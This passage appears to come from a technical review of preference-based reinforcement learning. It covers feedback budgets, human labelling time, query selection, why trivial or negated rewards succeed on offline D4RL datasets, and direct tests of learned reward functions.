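| Ranked lists | 45.9 | 74.8 |

Using eleven times as many pairs with the usual formula added less than six points. Switching to the linear formula without a ranked list added 13, and making both changes added 34. Much of LiRE's advantage over older methods therefore doesn't come from the number of pairs.

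The gain also varies a lot between tasks. With the linear formula, ranked lists raised the success rate from 8% to 79% on pressing a button behind a wall and from 11% to 52% on closing a box. On sweep, sweep-into, drawer-open and dial-turn, they changed it by no more than about two percentage points. With 1,000 labels on sweep, SeqRank reached 94% and LiRE 76%, although LiRE had five times as many pairs.

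Training the reward network for longer had an effect of similar size. When Choi and colleagues trained it for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, with no new labels, results rose from 40.4% to 56.7% for independent pairs with the exponential formula and from 45.9% to 74.6% for ranked lists. If each pass covers every pair, a method with more pairs also makes more updates per pass, which may explain part of LiRE's lead in the shorter runs. But the lead grew with longer training, so the lists evidently help in some other way too.

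Longer lists also improved performance. On a lever-pulling task, the success rate rose from 70% with separate pairs to 96% with lists of 100 labels and 99% with one list of 500. On this task, knowing how segments compare across the whole range helped more than seeing many different segments.

On the same task, LiRE did better with 30% of labels wrong than independent pairs did with none wrong, when both used the linear formula. A misplaced segment still belongs to many correct pairs, which may limit the effect of the error.

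There is little evidence from real labels. One of the researchers gave 200 labels for each method on a button-pressing task. With the linear formula, the success rates were 43% for independent pairs, 74% for SeqRank and 91% for LiRE.

A ranked list also makes labelling harder to divide among people, because each query depends on the previous answer. Five hundred people could judge 500 independent pairs at once, but at most five could work at once on five lists of 100 labels each. However, a person inserting a new clip into a list can watch it once and then compare it with several others, which could make each label quicker. The number of pairs per label doesn't account for either effect.

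### One unit of feedback

Even performance at a fixed budget depends on what the budget counts. It could be queries asked, labels received, clips watched or minutes spent.

The number of queries differs from the number of labels when a teacher can decline to answer. In *B-Pref*, the program asks a fixed number of queries per batch, whether or not the teacher answers them. If the Skip teacher declines 300 of 2,000 queries, the reward network learns from only 1,700 labels. A method that counts only answered queries could ask 300 more and still report a budget of 2,000. A person also spends time on skipped queries, because they must watch both clips before deciding that neither is worth judging.

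Segment length can make query budgets look more different than they are. For sweep-into, the largest budget is 50,000 queries in *PEBBLE* and 20,000 in *B-Pref*. But on robot-arm tasks, *PEBBLE* uses 10-step segments and *B-Pref* uses 25-step segments. Each query shows two segments, so both budgets amount to one million steps of recorded behaviour.

At the largest robot-arm and walker budgets in *B-Pref*, the teacher watches about as much behaviour as the agent produces until the labels run out. For the robot arm, the teacher answers 100 queries, which together contain 5,000 steps, for every 5,000 steps the agent takes. For the walker, it answers 200 queries, containing 20,000 steps, for every 20,000 the agent takes. Real users are unlikely to watch that much, so the smaller budgets are a better guide to practical use.

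A comparison takes two clips and a rating takes one, so with the same number of labels, the preference-based methods in Kharyal and colleagues' tests needed twice as many clips as R4. If the budget had counted clips instead, those methods would have received half as many labels, and R4's lead would probably have been larger.

Counting information instead of clips favours pairwise comparisons. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, or about 1.6 bits if the teacher can also answer "equal". On walker-walk, R4's simulated teacher begins with 16 rating classes, so each rating can carry up to four bits. R4 therefore received much more detailed answers for the same number of labels. A program can give these ratings instantly and consistently, but a person may find it hard to place a stumble in one of 16 classes.

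Kharyal and colleagues also tested ratings from eight people, who could choose their own number of classes and used between 4 and 12. Seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper. Agents trained on these ratings with R4 had a mean return of 1,410 on Hopper, compared with 724 for RbRL. On Reacher, the mean returns were −27.7 for R4 and −44.6 for RbRL. Both methods used ratings, so the study doesn't show whether people would have taught the agents better with comparisons.

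The participants rated 159 clips for Reacher or 115 for Hopper, but each reward network learned from a random 100 of them. They also rated practice clips, with no limit on the number. The reported budget of 100 therefore understates their work. Their average score on a workload questionnaire was 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Nobody in the study compared clips, so this score cannot show that rating clips is less tiring than comparing them.

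### Human time

Christiano and colleagues found that people took three to five seconds to answer a typical query. The table applies this rate to several budgets.

| Budget | Queries | Time at 3 seconds | Time at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, *PEBBLE*, human labels | 200 | 10 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Locomotion, *PEBBLE*, largest | 1,400 | 1.2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Walking tasks, *B-Pref*, largest | 2,000 | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
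| Robot-arm tasks, *B-Pref*, largest | 20,000 | 17 hours | 28 hours |
| Sweep-into and drawer-open, *PEBBLE*, largest | 50,000 | 42 hours | 69 hours |

A single user could manage the first three budgets, but the last two would take days of uninterrupted clicking for one robot skill. Success with 20,000 simulated labels is therefore weak evidence that a person could teach the task.

These times are also minimums. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, a session lasted about an hour and produced between 115 and 274 ratings, depending on whether the participant rated one task or both. That is 13 to 31 seconds per rating, including instructions, practice and questionnaires. Online methods add waiting time. With a budget of 20,000 answers, *B-Pref* would need a person for 200 sessions of five to eight minutes each, with a wait between sessions while the agent trains.

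In the *PEBBLE* experiments with real human labels, Lee and colleagues labelled one-second clips themselves, which took no more than an hour. They taught a hopper to do a backflip and a cart to swing a pole with 50 queries each, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. Christiano and colleagues had used 900 queries for a backflip, 18 times as many, but neither group scored the backflips, so the level of skill may have differed.

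### Costs outside the query count

A method can need fewer queries because it uses more of something else. A fuller account would add up the costs:

$$\text{total cost} = c_q Q + c_s S + c_d D$$

$Q$ is the number of queries, $S$ the number of environment steps and $D$ the number of demonstrations. Each $c$ is the cost of one unit.

Environment steps take little time in a simulator, but on a real robot they can take longer than the labeling. Suppose one method needs 1,000 queries and two million steps, and another needs 2,000 queries and half a million steps. At four seconds per query and 20 steps per second, the first takes 1.1 hours of human time and 28 hours of robot time, while the second takes 2.2 hours of human time and 7 hours of robot time. Most robot owners would choose the second method, even though the first is twice as feedback-efficient.

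Steps and queries also affect each other. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor feedback efficiency of earlier methods partly to their on-policy algorithms. An agent trained on-policy improves slowly, so the teacher has to answer more queries about poor behaviour.

Pre-training reduces the number of queries an agent needs but adds environment steps. In *B-Pref*, the agent explores for 10,000 steps with PEBBLE and 32,000 with PrefPPO before the first query. Query counts leave out these steps, but *PEBBLE* includes them in all its learning curves. The query count for SDP, Muslimani and Taylor's method, also leaves out its 50,000 automatically labelled steps.

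Demonstrations can reduce the number of early queries because the agent starts with some good behaviour for the teacher to judge. But a person who spends ten minutes providing them could have answered 120 to 200 queries instead, at three to five seconds each. Lee and colleagues avoided demonstrations for PEBBLE because suitable ones are often too expensive to obtain.

Offline methods depend on recordings, which also take effort to produce. For one of their datasets, Choi and colleagues recorded agents as they learned from the true reward. The count of 500 labels therefore doesn't include the effort of producing reasonably skilled behaviour, which a user without a reward would have to get another way.

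Vision-language models can label every pair, which reduces the human label count to zero. The drawbacks are then the computing required and wrong labels, which were common in the experiments of Li and colleagues. A mixed scheme could let the model label most pairs and send the uncertain ones to a person. Its human label count would be comparable with PEBBLE's only if the paper also reported how many labels the model gave and how many of those were wrong.

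Computation can substitute for labels in other ways. Nabail and colleagues' UBP2 uses it for planning, and Choi and colleagues gained 16 points just by training the reward network longer. A new method with a larger computing budget may therefore look more feedback-efficient than an older one that would have improved with the same budget.

### Choosing which queries to ask

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on quadruped-walk, with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random. The alternatives start from a larger random batch and select from it:

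- Disagreement sampling is the 2017 rule, based on several reward networks.
- Entropy sampling picks the pairs for which one network's predicted preference is closest to 50%.
- Coverage sampling picks pairs that are spread out, so that every pair in the batch is close to at least one that the teacher sees.

Disagreement and entropy can select different pairs. If three networks all predict 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum but there is no disagreement. If they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they disagree strongly. Lee and colleagues also tried combinations in which coverage sampling selects from the uncertain pairs.

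Disagreement and entropy sampling gave the highest returns. Coverage sampling did no better than random choice and took longer to compute. The version of coverage sampling tested also has a weakness: it measures distance on the concatenated states of both segments, so it treats the pair (A, B) as different from (B, A).

The Equal teacher gave more "equal" answers to the uncertain pairs than to random ones, yet the agents trained on uncertain pairs did better. A researcher who counted only definite preferences as useful feedback would have ranked the selection rules in the wrong order. An "equal" label can be informative if it corrects a network that predicted a difference.

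The advantage of uncertain pairs depends on the task. In *PEBBLE*, Lee and colleagues found no extra gain from them on the walker and the cheetah. Choi and colleagues added disagreement sampling to LiRE, which improved results on sweep-into and lever-pulling but worsened them on a button-pressing task. They suspect that disagreement sampling sometimes keeps selecting similar segments that are hard to tell apart. A human teacher would also take longer to judge such pairs and make more errors, so a rule that saves queries might not save time.

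R4 chooses single clips instead of pairs. Its program sorts the 50 most recent episodes by predicted return and draws a third of its clips from the top 30% and the rest from the other 70%. Half of the clips come from a random part of the episode and half from the part with the highest predicted return. The person therefore sees the agent's typical behaviour along with anything the reward network currently overrates.

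### When to ask

A feedback schedule determines how many queries each batch contains. *PEBBLE* uses batches of equal size. Christiano and colleagues made more queries at the start, when the reward network has had the least training. There is also a case for making more queries later, when the agent's behaviour is better and the clips are more relevant to the final policy.

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compared equal, decreasing and increasing batch sizes, using an oracle teacher and the same total number of queries. The decreasing schedule began with batches twice as large as the equal ones, and the increasing schedule with batches half as large. Neither brought a large gain over equal batches on most tasks.

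R4 collects feedback more often early in training and uses a rule to choose clips. Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 without this schedule or rule on three tasks, and it did about as well on two of them. Using both together gave small improvements.

Batch size can also change with the budget. On the walker, PEBBLE always receives its labels in ten batches, so a larger budget means more labels per batch. On the robot-arm tasks, the batch size stays the same for budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 queries, so labelling lasts longer with a larger budget, about 94,000 steps with 2,500 queries and 375,000 with 10,000. An agent with the larger budget therefore gets more labels and also gets them on later, more skilled behaviour. Its higher score doesn't show how much each contributed.

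## Whether a task needs the right reward at all

Benchmarks judge a learned reward by the policy that an agent learns from it, which assumes that a bad reward would produce a bad policy. On many popular offline datasets, however, agents do well with a reward of zero everywhere, and some do well with the true reward multiplied by −1. Performance on these datasets therefore can't show which learned reward is better.

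### The D4RL datasets

For Gym's Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, D4RL offers five datasets each, which differ in the skill of the agent that produced them.

| Dataset | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|
| random | an untrained agent |
| medium | a partly trained agent |
| medium-replay | everything that agent recorded while it was learning |
| medium-expert | a mixture of medium and expert recordings |
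| expert | a fully trained agent |

D4RL also includes Maze2D, in which the agent pushes a ball through a maze; Flow, a traffic simulation; and Franka Kitchen, in which a robot arm operates a kettle, a microwave, a light switch and cabinets. The recordings include the true reward for every step, but preference researchers hide it from the learner.

### Zero and constant rewards

Shin and colleagues tested whether agents need the rewards in these datasets. They trained agents on the true reward, on a reward of zero everywhere, and on a constant equal to the dataset's average reward. Their main results come from one algorithm, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), with three runs per setting.

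They summarise the loss from a trivial reward as a degradation percentage. Write $G$ for the return with the true reward, $A$ for the return with the average reward, $Z$ for the return with zero reward, and $U$ for the return of a policy that acts at random:

$$\text{degradation} = 100 \times \frac{\max\big(G - \max(A, Z, U),\ 0\big)}{G - \min(A, Z, U)}$$

On maze2d-umaze, the smaller maze, the return was 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the average reward, 55.0 with zero reward and 49.5 with random actions. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%. On hopper-medium, the return was 1,152 with the true reward and 1,193 with the average reward. The degradation is 0% because the average reward did better.

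Shin and colleagues counted a task as suitable for testing reward learning if the degradation was over 20%. The highest degradation on any of the five Hopper datasets was 1.2%. Of the HalfCheetah datasets, only the random one reached the threshold, at almost exactly 20%.

Two of the three Kitchen percentages don't follow from the printed returns. For kitchen-complete, the return is 0.3 with both the true reward and zero reward, which gives a degradation of 0%, but the table lists 25%. Rounding could explain this, since unrounded returns of 0.33 and 0.25 would give about 25%. For kitchen-mixed, the return is 0.3 with the true reward and 0.5 with the average reward, so the degradation must be 0% however the returns were rounded, but the table lists 16.7%.

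### Why copying is often enough

AWR trains its policy to imitate the recorded actions, and gives more weight to actions that led to better results than usual. The weight of an action is

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action in the recording, $V(s)$ is the estimated average return from that state, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours good results. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every action has a weight of 1. AWR then becomes behavioural cloning, which simply copies the recordings. Copying works well if the recorded agent was good.

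A constant reward other than zero can add information when recordings differ in length. If two Hopper recordings start from the same state and last 200 and 800 steps, a constant reward of 1 gives them returns of 200 and 800, so AWR favours the actions from the recording in which the robot stayed up longer. This would explain why AWR scored higher with the average reward than with zero on all five Hopper datasets. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, AWR scored higher with the average reward on three datasets and lower on two.

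A low degradation can also mean that the algorithm failed with every reward. On halfcheetah-expert, Shin and colleagues' AWR agents had returns of only 468 with the true reward and 511 with the average one, while D4RL's expert has a return of 12,135. BEAR, another algorithm they tried, reached 11,329 with the true reward and 11,269 with the average one, which better supports their claim that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data.

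### Different algorithms, different suitable tasks

Shin and colleagues repeated the test with three other offline algorithms, BCQ, BEAR and CQL, but divided by the absolute value of $G$ alone, which inflates the percentage when $G$ is near zero. For BCQ on halfcheetah-random, they reported a degradation of 134%, although the true reward gave −0.6 and the best trivial reward −1.5, a negligible difference on a task where random actions give −286.

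The table below applies the AWR formula to the published returns of all four algorithms. The kitchen-complete row keeps the published percentages because its returns are rounded too heavily to recompute them.

| Task | AWR | BCQ | BEAR | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 87 | 81 | 32 | 75 |
| maze2d-medium | 86 | 74 | 0 | 71 |
| flow-merge-random | 58 | 94 | 0 | 37 |
| halfcheetah-random | 20 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
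| kitchen-complete | 25 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 5 | 6 | 14 | 73 |
| hopper-medium | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whether a dataset needs the right reward therefore depends partly on the algorithm. CQL needed it on halfcheetah-medium-replay, while AWR could do almost as well without it. BEAR's zeros on maze2d-medium and flow-merge-random have a different cause, since it did worse than random actions even with the true reward. Researchers who use a new algorithm can't rely on AWR's results and need to run their own zero-reward agent.

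### The tasks that Shin and colleagues kept

They kept the first five tasks in the table and tested their preference-based method on them with an oracle teacher. They scale scores so that random actions get 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 100. They don't report the results for trivial rewards on this scale, but these are easy to convert. The kitchen figure assumes that the published degradation of 25% is correct.

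| Task | Best trivial reward | Random queries | Queries chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 78 | 94 |
| maze2d-medium | −11 | 72 | 86 |
| flow-merge-random | −73 | 110 | 89 |
| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 96 | 114 |
| kitchen-complete | 75 | 80 | 105 |

The mazes and the traffic task are good tests because almost the whole score depends on the learned reward. On halfcheetah-random, by contrast, a trivial reward already scores 80, and on kitchen-complete, learning from random queries added only about five points to a trivial reward's score. On hopper-medium, the learned rewards scored between 89 and 94, depending on how the program chose the queries, but the average reward, which needs no labels, would score 104. A score of 94 on that task therefore doesn't show that the method nearly recovered the true reward.

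The mazes needed only 10 to 15 labels per run. The evidence for choosing queries by disagreement is weaker than the table suggests. Shin and colleagues also report an average that gives the middle run four times the weight of each of the other two. On that measure, the lead over random queries shrinks from 15 points to less than 1 on the larger maze, and from 18 to 2 on halfcheetah-random. When they trained the policy with CQL instead of AWR, disagreement did worse than random choice on both mazes, scoring 55 against 87 on one and 33 against 41 on the other.

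They also ran a small study in which six people each answered 100 queries about the larger maze. With 15 of the pooled answers, the agent had a return of about 122, as it did with 15 oracle labels. The true reward gave 134.6, and a trivial reward gave at most 34.5. The human labels therefore contained the information that this task needs.

### New behaviours from old recordings

A more direct way to make the reward matter is to require behaviour that the recordings don't show. Shin and colleagues did this with an open maze in which the recorded agent had only travelled between random points. They taught new agents to circle the maze in either direction, stay near the top, or trace a "Z" or a digital "2". One of the researchers gave the labels for the counter-clockwise orbit. No recording contained a complete orbit, so the agent had to join parts of different journeys. In another maze, an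 agent learned from 25 actively chosen queries to avoid a forbidden region on its way to the goal.

They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions in a task with a pole on a moving cart. Each episode lasted 200 steps, even if the pole fell. They then taught the agent three behaviours and counted the steps in which it performed each one.

| Behaviour | Steps in the recordings | Steps after training |
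|---|---|---|
| Balancing the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spinning it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spinning it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The same recordings produced both clockwise and counter-clockwise spinning, so the difference must come from the labels. No trivial reward could produce both. This design is useful for any benchmark because an agent that ignores the reward can't do well on two opposite goals with the same dataset. But somebody has to define a score for each new goal, and for most of the maze shapes the only evidence is pictures.

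### The survival instinct

Agents with wrong rewards sometimes do much better than the behavior in the recordings, which copying can't explain. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to pessimism, a standard feature of offline algorithms. An offline agent can't try unfamiliar actions, so the algorithm assumes they would turn out badly. The agent therefore learns to stay in situations that the recordings cover.

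Hopper recordings stop when the robot falls. An agent has to avoid falling to stay within the recordings for long, and the recorded robots that stayed up longest were mostly hopping forward. The agent can therefore learn to hop even if the reward contains nothing about hopping.

Suppose the reward is always zero, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the algorithm assigns a value of −1 to leaving the recorded situations. Falling after 50 steps then has a discounted value of −0.61, while falling after 500 steps has a value of −0.007. The agent will therefore delay falling, and avoid it altogether if it can.

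Pessimism can even outweigh a negated reward. Suppose that the reward is −3 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, so staying within the recordings forever has a value of −3/(1 − 0.99), or −300. If the algorithm assigns −600 to anything unfamiliar, staying is still the better option for the agent. Behavioural cloning copies the usual action in each state without looking ahead, even if that action leads to a fall later.

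Formally, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. With $\tilde r$ for the wrong reward and $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ for the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under it, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

Li and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is nearly optimal under the true reward if the recordings cover the best policy's behaviour and have a "positive bias". Positive bias means that any policy that nearly solves the constrained problem also has a high true return. Expert recordings have this bias because a policy can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Recordings can also have it when the longer ones are better, as with Hopper.

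The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a dataset such as hopper-medium, since recordings of a partly trained agent are unlikely to include the best possible policy's behavior. It is still a plausible explanation for the results there.

### Results with zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues trained five offline algorithms on all fifteen locomotion datasets, with ten runs per setting. They used the true reward, a reward of zero, a random reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and the negated true reward. The table shows D4RL scores for behavioural cloning and for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm.

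| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true | ATAC, zero | ATAC, random | ATAC, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| walker2d-medium | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19 | 86 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

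On hopper-medium, agents trained on any of the three wrong rewards outperformed the agent trained on the true one. The robot stayed up for 457 steps on average in the recorded data, while the agent trained on zero reward nearly always lasted the full 1,000.

The medium-replay recordings come from many stages of training, so an agent can stay within the recorded behavior in more ways, including poor ones. It needs the reward to tell good behavior from poor, and the wrong rewards lowered its score by 19 points or more. Even so, on walker2d-medium-replay, an agent trained with a zero reward scored 67, compared with 19 for cloning.

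HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so the agent can't learn anything from their length. Agents trained on wrong rewards did little better than cloning on HalfCheetah, and much worse than cloning on halfcheetah-medium-expert. That dataset mixes poor and excellent running in recordings of equal length, so it is one of the better locomotion datasets for testing a learned reward.

Over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, ATAC averaged 84 with the true reward and 70 with a reward of zero. The six combinations that Yuan and colleagues trained on learned rewards averaged between 51 and 75 over nine Gym datasets with scripted labels. A method could therefore rank among the best of these six without learning anything about the task.

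### Two complications

Most offline preference-based papers train the policy with IQL, not ATAC. IQL appears to depend much more on the reward than ATAC does, but its scores on hopper-medium-replay don't show that it needs the right reward there. It scored 61 with the true reward and 17 with a reward of zero. For the runs with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the steps in which the robot falls, so that falling would count as leaving the recordings. With the true reward and the same steps removed, IQL scored only 6.

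CQL has the same problem on walker2d-medium. It scored 81 with the true reward and 2 with zero reward, but removing the falls also lowered its score with the true reward to 2. Removing the falls hardly changed ATAC's scores, so its comparisons are more reliable. HalfCheetah has no falls to remove, and there the true reward clearly helped IQL on medium-expert (95, against 57 with zero reward) but not much on expert (97 against 93).

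The other complication is that Li and colleagues used the true reward to tune each algorithm's pessimism. For each dataset and each training reward, they tried up to four settings, kept the one that scored best on the true reward in trial runs, and trained ten new agents with it. Even the zero-reward agents therefore benefited from some knowledge of the task. But preference-based methods usually benefit from the same kind of tuning, so a tuned zero-reward agent is a fair baseline for them.

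### Measuring the bias of a dataset

To estimate a dataset's positive bias, Li and colleagues compare the best achievable return $J^*$ with the worst result among the three wrong rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\big(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\big)}$$

If $J^*$ is the expert's score of 100, ATAC's results give estimates of about 12 for hopper-medium and 1.7 for halfcheetah-medium-expert. The estimate is infinite if ATAC matches the expert's score with all three wrong rewards.

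This measure suits their question of how robust an algorithm is to any wrong reward, but it is too lenient for a preference benchmark, where a single trivial reward that works is enough to undermine the test. If zero reward scored 95 and the negated reward scored 5, the estimated bias would be only about 1.05, yet a learned reward would have only five points left to gain. The formula that Shin and colleagues used avoids this problem by taking the best trivial result.

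### Robot-arm recordings

The same effect can appear in manipulation tasks. Li and colleagues made datasets for 15 Meta-World tasks, each with 10 recordings of a scripted expert and 100 of the same expert with random noise added to its actions. They ended a recording when the arm succeeded and tested each agent on 50 new goal positions.

ATAC succeeded at opening a door in 100% of episodes with either the true reward or a reward of zero, and in 95% with the negated reward. For inserting a peg, it succeeded in 92% of episodes with the negated reward and 82% with the true one. The true reward mattered more for inserting an object by hand, where ATAC succeeded in 80% of episodes with it and 36% with a reward of zero.

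Ending the recordings at success helps to explain these results. The algorithm treats a marked success as a state where the agent can stay forever, whereas failed recordings run out after 500 steps. A pessimistic agent therefore heads for success to avoid running out of recorded situations. A dataset designer can thus reveal the task just by choosing where to stop recording. Li and colleagues note that Meta-World's normal recordings, which all last 500 steps, generally lack this bias.

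Choi and colleagues built new Meta-World and Control Suite datasets in response to these findings. They also considered the earlier purpose-built datasets too limited, because researchers had tested them with 100 labels or fewer.

Choi and colleagues made two kinds of dataset. The medium-replay recordings come from the replay buffers of agents such as SAC as they learned the task, so they contain failures, partial successes and good attempts. The medium-expert recordings come from an expert with noise added to its actions, much like those of Li and colleagues. Choi and colleagues base most of their analysis on medium-replay, which is probably the safer choice because varied recordings make it harder to succeed just by staying close to them.

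The table shows how much the reward matters on medium-replay. It gives success rates in per cent for three rewards, all with IQL and the same recordings. The two learned rewards each used 500 labels. LiRE built ranked lists, while the standard method used independent pairs.

| Task | Standard learned reward | LiRE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press, from above, behind a wall | 0 | 79 | 56 |
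| Button-press, from above | 10 | 67 | 88 |
| Box-close | 10 | 52 | 93 |
| Sweep-into | 25 | 49 | 79 |
| Drawer-open | 98 | 99 | 100 |

On the first four tasks, changing only the reward changed the success rate by 50 points or more, so the recordings alone evidently don't determine the policy. Drawer-open can't distinguish between the three rewards, and its high scores could mean that the reward is easy to learn or that the agent hardly needs it.

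The Control Suite datasets vary in the same way. On humanoid-walk with 500 labels, LiRE had a return of 104, compared with 251 using the true reward, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. On walker-walk, the returns were 822 and 840.

A wide spread in scores across rewards is strong evidence that the reward matters. A zero-reward agent is still needed to measure how much each method contributes, because a badly learned reward can be worse than none. For example, if cloning the recordings closed the box in 30% of episodes, a learned reward that scored 10% would have hurt performance, and part of the 52% success rate could be achieved without labels. APPO, an offline preference-based method from 2025, also uses the Meta-World datasets, so the same baseline would help readers interpret its scores.

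### The case for still using D4RL

D4RL's locomotion datasets have remained popular. Both Yuan and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used them in 2024, after the warnings had appeared. They are still worth using because they have published reference scores, many earlier methods to compare with, and, unusually, labels from real people. Dropping them would make it harder to study human errors.

The datasets can also reveal when a learned reward does harm, for example if an agent trained on it scores 60 on hopper-medium and one trained on a zero reward scores 94. But they can't support the claim that a method has learned the task's reward unless its agent clearly beats one trained on a zero reward.

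The simplest remedy is to add a zero-reward row to every results table, using the same algorithm, settings and number of runs as the other rows. This needs no labels and takes no more compute than one extra method. Readers could then see that a score of 94 is weak evidence of a good learned reward on hopper-medium but strong evidence on a maze. Averages over all the datasets would still be misleading, because the uninformative datasets shrink the differences between methods. Reporting separate averages for datasets where the reward matters would avoid this.

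### Online tasks

Online agents have no recordings to stay close to, so a trivial reward helps them much less. In an online walking task with episodes of fixed length, every policy has the same return under a constant reward. SAC also rewards randomness in the agent's actions, so with a constant reward the agent would learn to act as randomly as possible. PPO would get no signal to change its pre-trained policy. A negated reward would be worse, since the agent is free to explore and could learn to lie on the ground.

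Shin and colleagues cite a warning from Freire and colleagues that a constant reward of +1 or −1 is often enough to imitate an agent on standard online tasks. This applies mainly to tasks where the agent's behaviour can end the episode. *B-Pref* uses episodes of fixed length, so the survival instinct is not a reason to distrust its results.

A constant-reward agent is still worth running online because it shows how much of the score comes from pre-training and from how the task awards points. On quadruped-walk, an agent that happened to be standing after PEBBLE's pre-training would get a return of nearly 500 without any labels.

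Online tasks may also need a tougher check than training with a constant reward. A constant reward will usually fail because the agent has to explore towards the goal, but a crude reward, such as the puck's distance from the hole in sweep-into, might work. If an agent trained on that distance alone succeeds as often as one trained on the full reward, the success rate can't show whether a preference-based method learned anything about gripping.

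## Testing the learned reward itself

A policy's score is only indirect evidence about the reward it was trained on. A robot arm that maximises a crude reward may still sweep the puck into the hole, which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call a false positive in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. An arm with an excellent reward may also fail because training went badly, which they call a false negative.

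In one example of a false positive, an agent can go to three places. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets a perfect score. If a wall later blocks A, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

On one Walker2d dataset in the offline experiments of Yuan and colleagues, TD3BC did badly with crowd labels that were good enough for IQL, so its poor result is likely a false negative.

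Direct tests of the reward can help to separate these causes. Most of them are also much cheaper than training a policy.

### Accuracy on held-out labels

The simplest test is to hold out some labelled pairs of segments and measure how often the preferred segment has the higher total learned reward. Random guessing scores 50%. The test doesn't require knowing the true reward, so a real user can run it too.

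Easy pairs can inflate accuracy. Suppose 80% of the held-out pairs compare a walking robot with one on the floor, and the rest compare two upright gaits. A reward that measures only torso height gets all the easy pairs right and half of the others. Its accuracy is 90%, but an agent trained on it could stand still instead of walking.

Held-out pairs usually come from the same recordings as the training pairs, so they share any misleading patterns. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this problem in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated arm faces two cubes and should handle the larger one. During training, the larger cube always has the same colour within a task, for example red for picking. The second test swaps the colours. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a standard Bradley-Terry reward trained on each task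 separately, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Exact states, same colours | Exact states, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98 | 54 | 83 | 17 |
| Push | 100 | 99 | 100 | 61 |
| Place | 100 | 83 | 98 | 46 |
| Pull | 100 | 87 | 100 | 5 |

On the pulling task with images, accuracy falls from 100% to 5% when the colours change, so the network had evidently learned to favour a colour. Accuracy with unchanged colours doesn't predict this drop or which tasks will lose the most accuracy.

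More labels of the same kind can't distinguish between the two explanations, because each label fits both. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number of queries per task from 200 to 2,000, the two baseline methods improved only marginally.

The paper's own method, ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trains the network to base the preference on the features of the clip that match the reason. With exact states and two training tasks, its accuracy on picking with swapped colours was 82%, against 60% for a network that learned both tasks without reasons. This is a favourable case because a program supplied the reasons, and they name exactly the feature that the test varies. With four training tasks, the same version of ReCouPLe did slightly worse on pulling than the network without reasons (86% against 91%).

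The ReCouPLe experiments also tested whether a learned reward transfers to a new task. The networks trained on three Meta-World tasks (push, push with a wall, and pick-and-place with a wall) and were then tested on pick-and-place without the wall. The network without reasons reached 55% accuracy, and the better version of ReCouPLe reached 66%. But the network without reasons reached only 58% on pick-and-place with the wall, a task it had trained on. Its 55% is therefore weak evidence about transfer, because it had hardly learned the related task.

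Finally, they used the learned rewards to train offline agents. Rewards with higher accuracy on swapped colours or on the new task generally produced more successful agents. This is some evidence that accuracy predicts success when the test pairs differ from the training pairs in certain ways, but it comes from a handful of methods with three runs each.

### Correlation along trajectories

Another test compares the learned reward with the true reward at each time step, as Lee and colleagues did in their plots for sweep-into. The Pearson correlation summarises such a plot in one number, from −1 to 1. It is unaffected by scale and constant offsets but, unlike held-out accuracy, depends on the relative sizes of the rewards.

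The result depends on which agent produced the plotted episodes. If the arm never gets the puck into the hole, the plot contains no information about the reward for finishing. Episodes from several agents of different skill, or from an agent trained on the true reward, give a better test.

### Different rewards, same ranking of policies

Averaging the squared differences between two rewards fails as a way to compare them, because very different rewards can rank all policies identically. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 makes the difference enormous but leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding a constant also leaves the ranking unchanged if episodes have a fixed length. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that similar rewards can also rank policies differently. If $r$ lies between 0 and 1, then 0.001$r$ and −0.001$r$ never differ by more than 0.002, yet they rank the policies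 in opposite orders.

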